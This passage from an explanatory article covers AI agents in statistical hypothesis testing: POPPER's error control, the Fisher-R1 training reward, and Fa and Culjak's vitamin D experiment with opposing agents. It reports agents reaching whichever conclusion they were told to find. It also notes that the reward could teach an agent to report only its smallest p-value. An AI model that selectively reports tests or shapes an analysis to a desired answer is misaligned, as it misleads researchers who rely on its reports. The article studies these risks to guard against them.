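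Huang, Jin and colleagues tested the system on published hypotheses from six fields and on hypotheses about genes. They shuffled the columns to create null data and set α to 10%. The table shows results for the hypotheses from six fields and for the gene hypotheses about interleukin-2.

| System | False positives: mixed | False positives: interleukin-2 | Real effects found: mixed | Real effects found: interleukin-2 |
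|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| POPPER without its relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |
| Fisher's method for combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary coding agent | 7.8% | 0.0% | 38.3% | 1.0% |
| POPPER with Claude Haiku 3.5 | 23.0% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 83.5% |

The results in every row but the last came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old. POPPER kept its false positive rate near 10% and found many more real effects than the ordinary agent, which rarely accepted any hypothesis about interleukin-2. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians did the same task about as well as POPPER but took almost ten times as long.

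POPPER's mathematical guarantee does not hold if the agent breaks the conditions it depends on. With the weaker Haiku model, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. Huang, Jin and colleagues found that the most common cause of POPPER's errors was misinterpreting a p-value (36%).

The first condition is especially hard to meet with observational data. Suppose the main null hypothesis is that smaller classes do not raise scores, and an agent tests a second null hypothesis, that class size and scores are unrelated. Poverty can create a relationship between them even if class size has no effect, so the agent could correctly reject the second hypothesis without learning whether the first is false. POPPER uses another language model to check that each test is relevant, and removing this check raised false positives from 8% to 34% on the interleukin-2 data. That experiment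 shuffled the columns, which also removes confounding, so it does not show how well the check would catch the error in the class-size example.

Stricter control has a price. With κ = 0.5, a single test needs

p ≤ (0.5/10)² = 0.0025

to pass by itself, although an ordinary test at the same 10% level would need only p ≤ 0.1. An agent can make up for this by running more tests, provided that the data offer more relevant evidence. Asking an agent to be stricter can cost even more: under Liu's 5% rule, GPT-6.1 Sol missed nearly every real effect.

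### Training an agent to choose a suitable test

None of these procedures helps much if the agent chooses an unsuitable test. Miao, Mu and colleagues trained an agent, Fisher-R1, to choose better tests. They generated 8,642 simulated tasks with known reference answers, including some with no effect and some with outliers or missing values. They first trained the model on 3,851 worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used reinforcement learning on the simulated tasks, with a reward for each answer.

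Nine-tenths of the reward depended on the reported p-value and one-tenth on the final decision. To score a p-value, they converted both it and the reference value to distances from zero on a standard bell curve, z. The score was

exp(−|z_reported − z_reference|).

If the reference p-value is 0.051 and the agent reports 0.049, it scores about 0.98 on this part of the reward, even though it wrongly calls the result significant at the 5% level. If the reference is 0.018 and the agent reports 0.07, it scores about 0.57. The reward therefore gives the agent little reason to treat 0.05 as a sharp threshold.

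On the 425 tasks of P-Bench, the 14-billion-parameter version succeeded 21% more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and up to 26% more often on the hardest tasks. These are relative gains, so a 21% gain would raise a 50% success rate to about 60%. The larger model's lower score suggests that general ability does not guarantee good statistical judgement.

The training addresses unsuitable tests but not selective reporting. Each task has one hypothesis and one reference answer. The reward does not depend on how many tests the agent tried or whether it disclosed them, so an agent could learn to compute p-values correctly and still report only the smallest one.

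### Experiments that could refute the claim

More analysis of the same data often cannot settle which explanation is right. For example, in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from an American health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both agents had to use defensible methods, and both got the result they were told to find.

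The first agent reported that an extra 10 units of vitamin D went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second reported an increase of 0.0005 points per unit (p = 0.855). On the same scale of 10 units, the results are

| Agent's aim | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a relationship | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find none | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The second interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect that the first found.

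Fa and Culjak propose that every claim from an agent's data analysis should come with the best available attempt to refute it. Such attempts used to take too much time, but an agent can now run them almost as easily as the original analysis. Reviewers could also use agents to try to refute a paper's main claim. One of the two open-ended research runs that Kirgis and colleagues examined provides some support, because a fairer comparison led the agent to withdraw its main claim.

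However, an agent told to refute a claim can be as biased as one told to support it. The second vitamin D agent was in effect a refuter, and its null result came from an imprecise analysis. A user could reduce this risk by fixing the test in advance and requiring it to be precise enough to detect an effect of a stated size, because failing to find an effect is otherwise weak evidence that none exists.

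Some refutations require new data. So far, POPPER's tests have used only existing databases, and Fa and Culjak argue that agents should also design experiments to distinguish between competing explanations. In the vitamin D example, depressed people may spend less time outdoors and so produce less vitamin D. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to take vitamin D or a placebo, but a trial would take far more time and money than another analysis. Ding and colleagues found that there are still almost no independent checks for confounding in comparisons designed by agents.
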